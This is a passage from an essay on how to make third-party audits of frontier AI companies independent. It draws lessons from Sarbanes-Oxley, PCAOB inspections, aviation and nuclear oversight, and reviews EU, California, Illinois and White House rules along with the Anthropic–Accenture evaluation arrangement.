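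Research on partner rotation is mixed. One study found that American companies discovered more past errors after a new partner arrived. Another, using PCAOB data, found little evidence of a benefit, although the new partners' teams worked longer hours. Interviews with auditors after the Act suggested that managers often still had the most influence over the choice of auditor, even though the decision formally belonged to the committee.

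The largest costs came from a requirement that managers and auditors report on a company's financial controls. Financial Executives International, a trade group, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion and found that they had spent an average of $4.4 million each on compliance in the first year. Costs later fell, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's report. The largest AI developers could easily afford a similar expense, but it might ruin a start-up.

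### Who protects the overseer?

The PCAOB's inspections resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, and an audit firm can defeat them by learning in advance which audits will be inspected. In 2015, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of audits that the board planned to inspect. Other people, including a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more lists over the next two years. KPMG staff used the information to review and revise their paperwork before the inspectors came. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams.

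The inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

Politicians can weaken the board more easily than audit firms can. Sarbanes-Oxley originally allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC has replaced the chair after every change of president since 2017. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, a plan that failed only because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. Two months later the SEC pushed out the chair, Erica Williams. It then approved a board budget of about $362 million for 2026, 9% less than the year before. In January 2026 it appointed a new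 chair, a former partner at Ernst & Young, another of the four largest firms.

These changes do not prove that the board has become lenient. The Act allows two accountants on the five-member board because their expertise was expected to be useful, but an accountant can become chair only after five years out of practice. The smaller budget may also reflect savings. But the board's leaders lost their job security even though its income never depended on the firms' goodwill.

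### Levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar overseer for AI auditors, a non-profit that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. The evidence on PCAOB inspections makes this one of the proposal's better-supported parts.

The paper also grades audits into four levels by how much a reader can rely on them. At the first level, an auditor mainly examines one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at the whole company, including how managers make safety decisions. Bodkin and colleagues note that this auditor would need deep access for months and the authority to interview staff. At the third and fourth levels, the auditor takes progressively less on trust. The paper recommends the first level for every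 leading developer and the second for the most advanced developers in the near future.

The grades could prevent a common misunderstanding. A company might advertise a clean first-level audit as proof that its model is safe, even though the auditor examined only the evidence it was given. The paper also proposes that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change, so that no one relies on a May report after the company retrains the model in June.

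To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff moving between auditors and companies in either direction. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of confirming the company's. The proposal offers no specific alternative to having companies pay for audits, but calls for an urgent search for one. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would gain work and influence from more auditing. That is a reason to read its cost estimates sceptically, but it doesn't make the safeguards worse.

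### What the rules require

Governments and companies have so far adopted only parts of this.

| | Outside assessment | Independence | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Evaluators must not depend on the company | Treats non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy safety culture |
| California, SB 53 | Not required, but companies must disclose how far they used it | No rules | Protects safety staff who go to officials or managers |
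| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Auditor must be independent | Bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel |
| White House Accord | Promised, with no stated frequency | Requires it but does not define it | Not among the four commitments |

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, qualified outside evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. A company may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough and found nobody suitable, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. A company could meet the second condition fairly easily by offering evaluators unattractive terms. It would still have to explain the missing evaluation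 to the EU AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The code also protects independent researchers who test a released model. Companies promise not to train on their tests without permission, and not to retaliate against them for publishing if they act responsibly. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety policy that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If they change the policy, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which addresses the unannounced changes that Stelling and colleagues found. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small compared with the value of a launch. According to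 a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. They may warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same test, and Moberly's figures suggest that the test may not help many people.

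This part of the law does not protect employees who take their concerns to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak's reported warnings inside OpenAI might qualify for protection, depending on what he said and how a court interpreted it, but a conversation with METR would not. Embedded assessors are not protected either, because the law covers a developer's employees and they work for someone else.

In September 2026 California added rules for AI auditors without requiring any AI company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will require auditors of compliance with state AI law to register, and that they can seek a further state credential under a second law, SB 813. If a company is sued over harm from its model, a court may take such an audit into account. This gives companies a reason to commission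 audits, but also to look for an auditor who will find little. AB 1405 expressly lets the audited company pay for the audit, but it requires auditors to report any important gaps in what they could see and protects auditors' employees who report misconduct.

Illinois has the strictest audit rule. Companies will publish redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Officials will be able to see what a company removed. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois law requires private auditors to make highly subjective judgements.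 The objection is fair while companies write their own safety policies in vague terms, but clearer policies would be a better answer than no audit.

The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not say who may assess a company or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but Sarbanes-Oxley banned much the same arrangement for accountants.

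The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the lack of licensing as an advantage, because companies can choose their own auditor and avoid the usual problems of government licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break a public promise. That would work best against a company that hired no auditor. A company that hired a friendly auditor could say it had kept its promise, because the Accord never defined "independent".

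### Independence against expertise

Most of the people who understand AI models best have worked for the companies that build them. Suppose 200 people are qualified to lead an audit and 120 of them have worked for one of the four leading developers, 30 at each. A rule that excludes everyone who has worked in the industry leaves 80 people. A rule that only bars people from auditing their own former employer loses far less expertise, because it leaves 170 people for each audit. But this rule lets auditors assess their former employer's competitors, and an auditor who may still own shares in that employer would have a reason to be harsh on them.

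Access creates a similar difficulty. An outsider who tests a model for two weeks learns little, while an assessor who spends six months inside the company learns a great deal but also gets to know the engineers. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. The outsider finds three and reports them all. The embedded assessor finds eight but reports only six, leaving out two to spare colleagues trouble. The public is still better off with the embedded assessor, who would have to leave out more than five faults to report fewer than the outsider. The calculation changes if some faults matter more than others, because an assessor under pressure will most likely leave out the ones that would delay a launch.

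### The case for keeping checkers close

Defenders of close oversight argue not only that it is convenient but, more strongly, that people tell the truth more readily to someone they trust, and a checker needs to hear about mistakes that never reach a record. American aviation partly supports this. In the 1970s the FAA wanted pilots to report their own errors, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which keeps names confidential and has no power to penalise anyone. If every AI assessor behaved like a prosecutor, engineers would say as little as possible, and a formally independent team might report on a company it did not understand.

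Closeness can also prevent harm earlier. A checker who sits in design meetings can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it. If an outsider finds the same fault a week before launch, the company will have strong reasons to dispute it. Strict separation may therefore make the product worse even if it makes the checker's report better.

A checker can be close to the work without depending on the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They have wide access and talk to the staff every day, but the commission pays them, decides their promotions and normally moves them after seven years at most. Similarly, pilots confide in the aviation reporting scheme because NASA runs it, rather than their airline or the FAA.

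Resident inspectors are expensive, and they can still come to share a company's outlook. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Rotating inspectors between companies would also be harder in AI, because there are only a few leading developers and an inspector who spends years away from their systems will fall behind. Embedded assessors therefore also need a team less close to the company to repeat part of their work, even though that team will understand less of what it sees.

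The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to work closely with a company but stay independent of it. In its letter, the Forum asks that they have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, but no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Anthropic's first large arrangement for outside evaluation lacks independent funding. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work for now, but says it eventually wants public or pooled money to replace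 its own. The two companies also have a business partnership, announced in December 2025, to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models. An accounting firm with comparable ties to a client it audited would face serious questions about its independence under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Anthropic is also discussing a similar pilot with METR, which would use its own money. If both pilots go ahead with the same access, anyone could compare what METR and Accenture report about the same models. The two teams would differ in more than their funding, but if METR reported a serious fault that Accenture left out, the omission would need an explanation.
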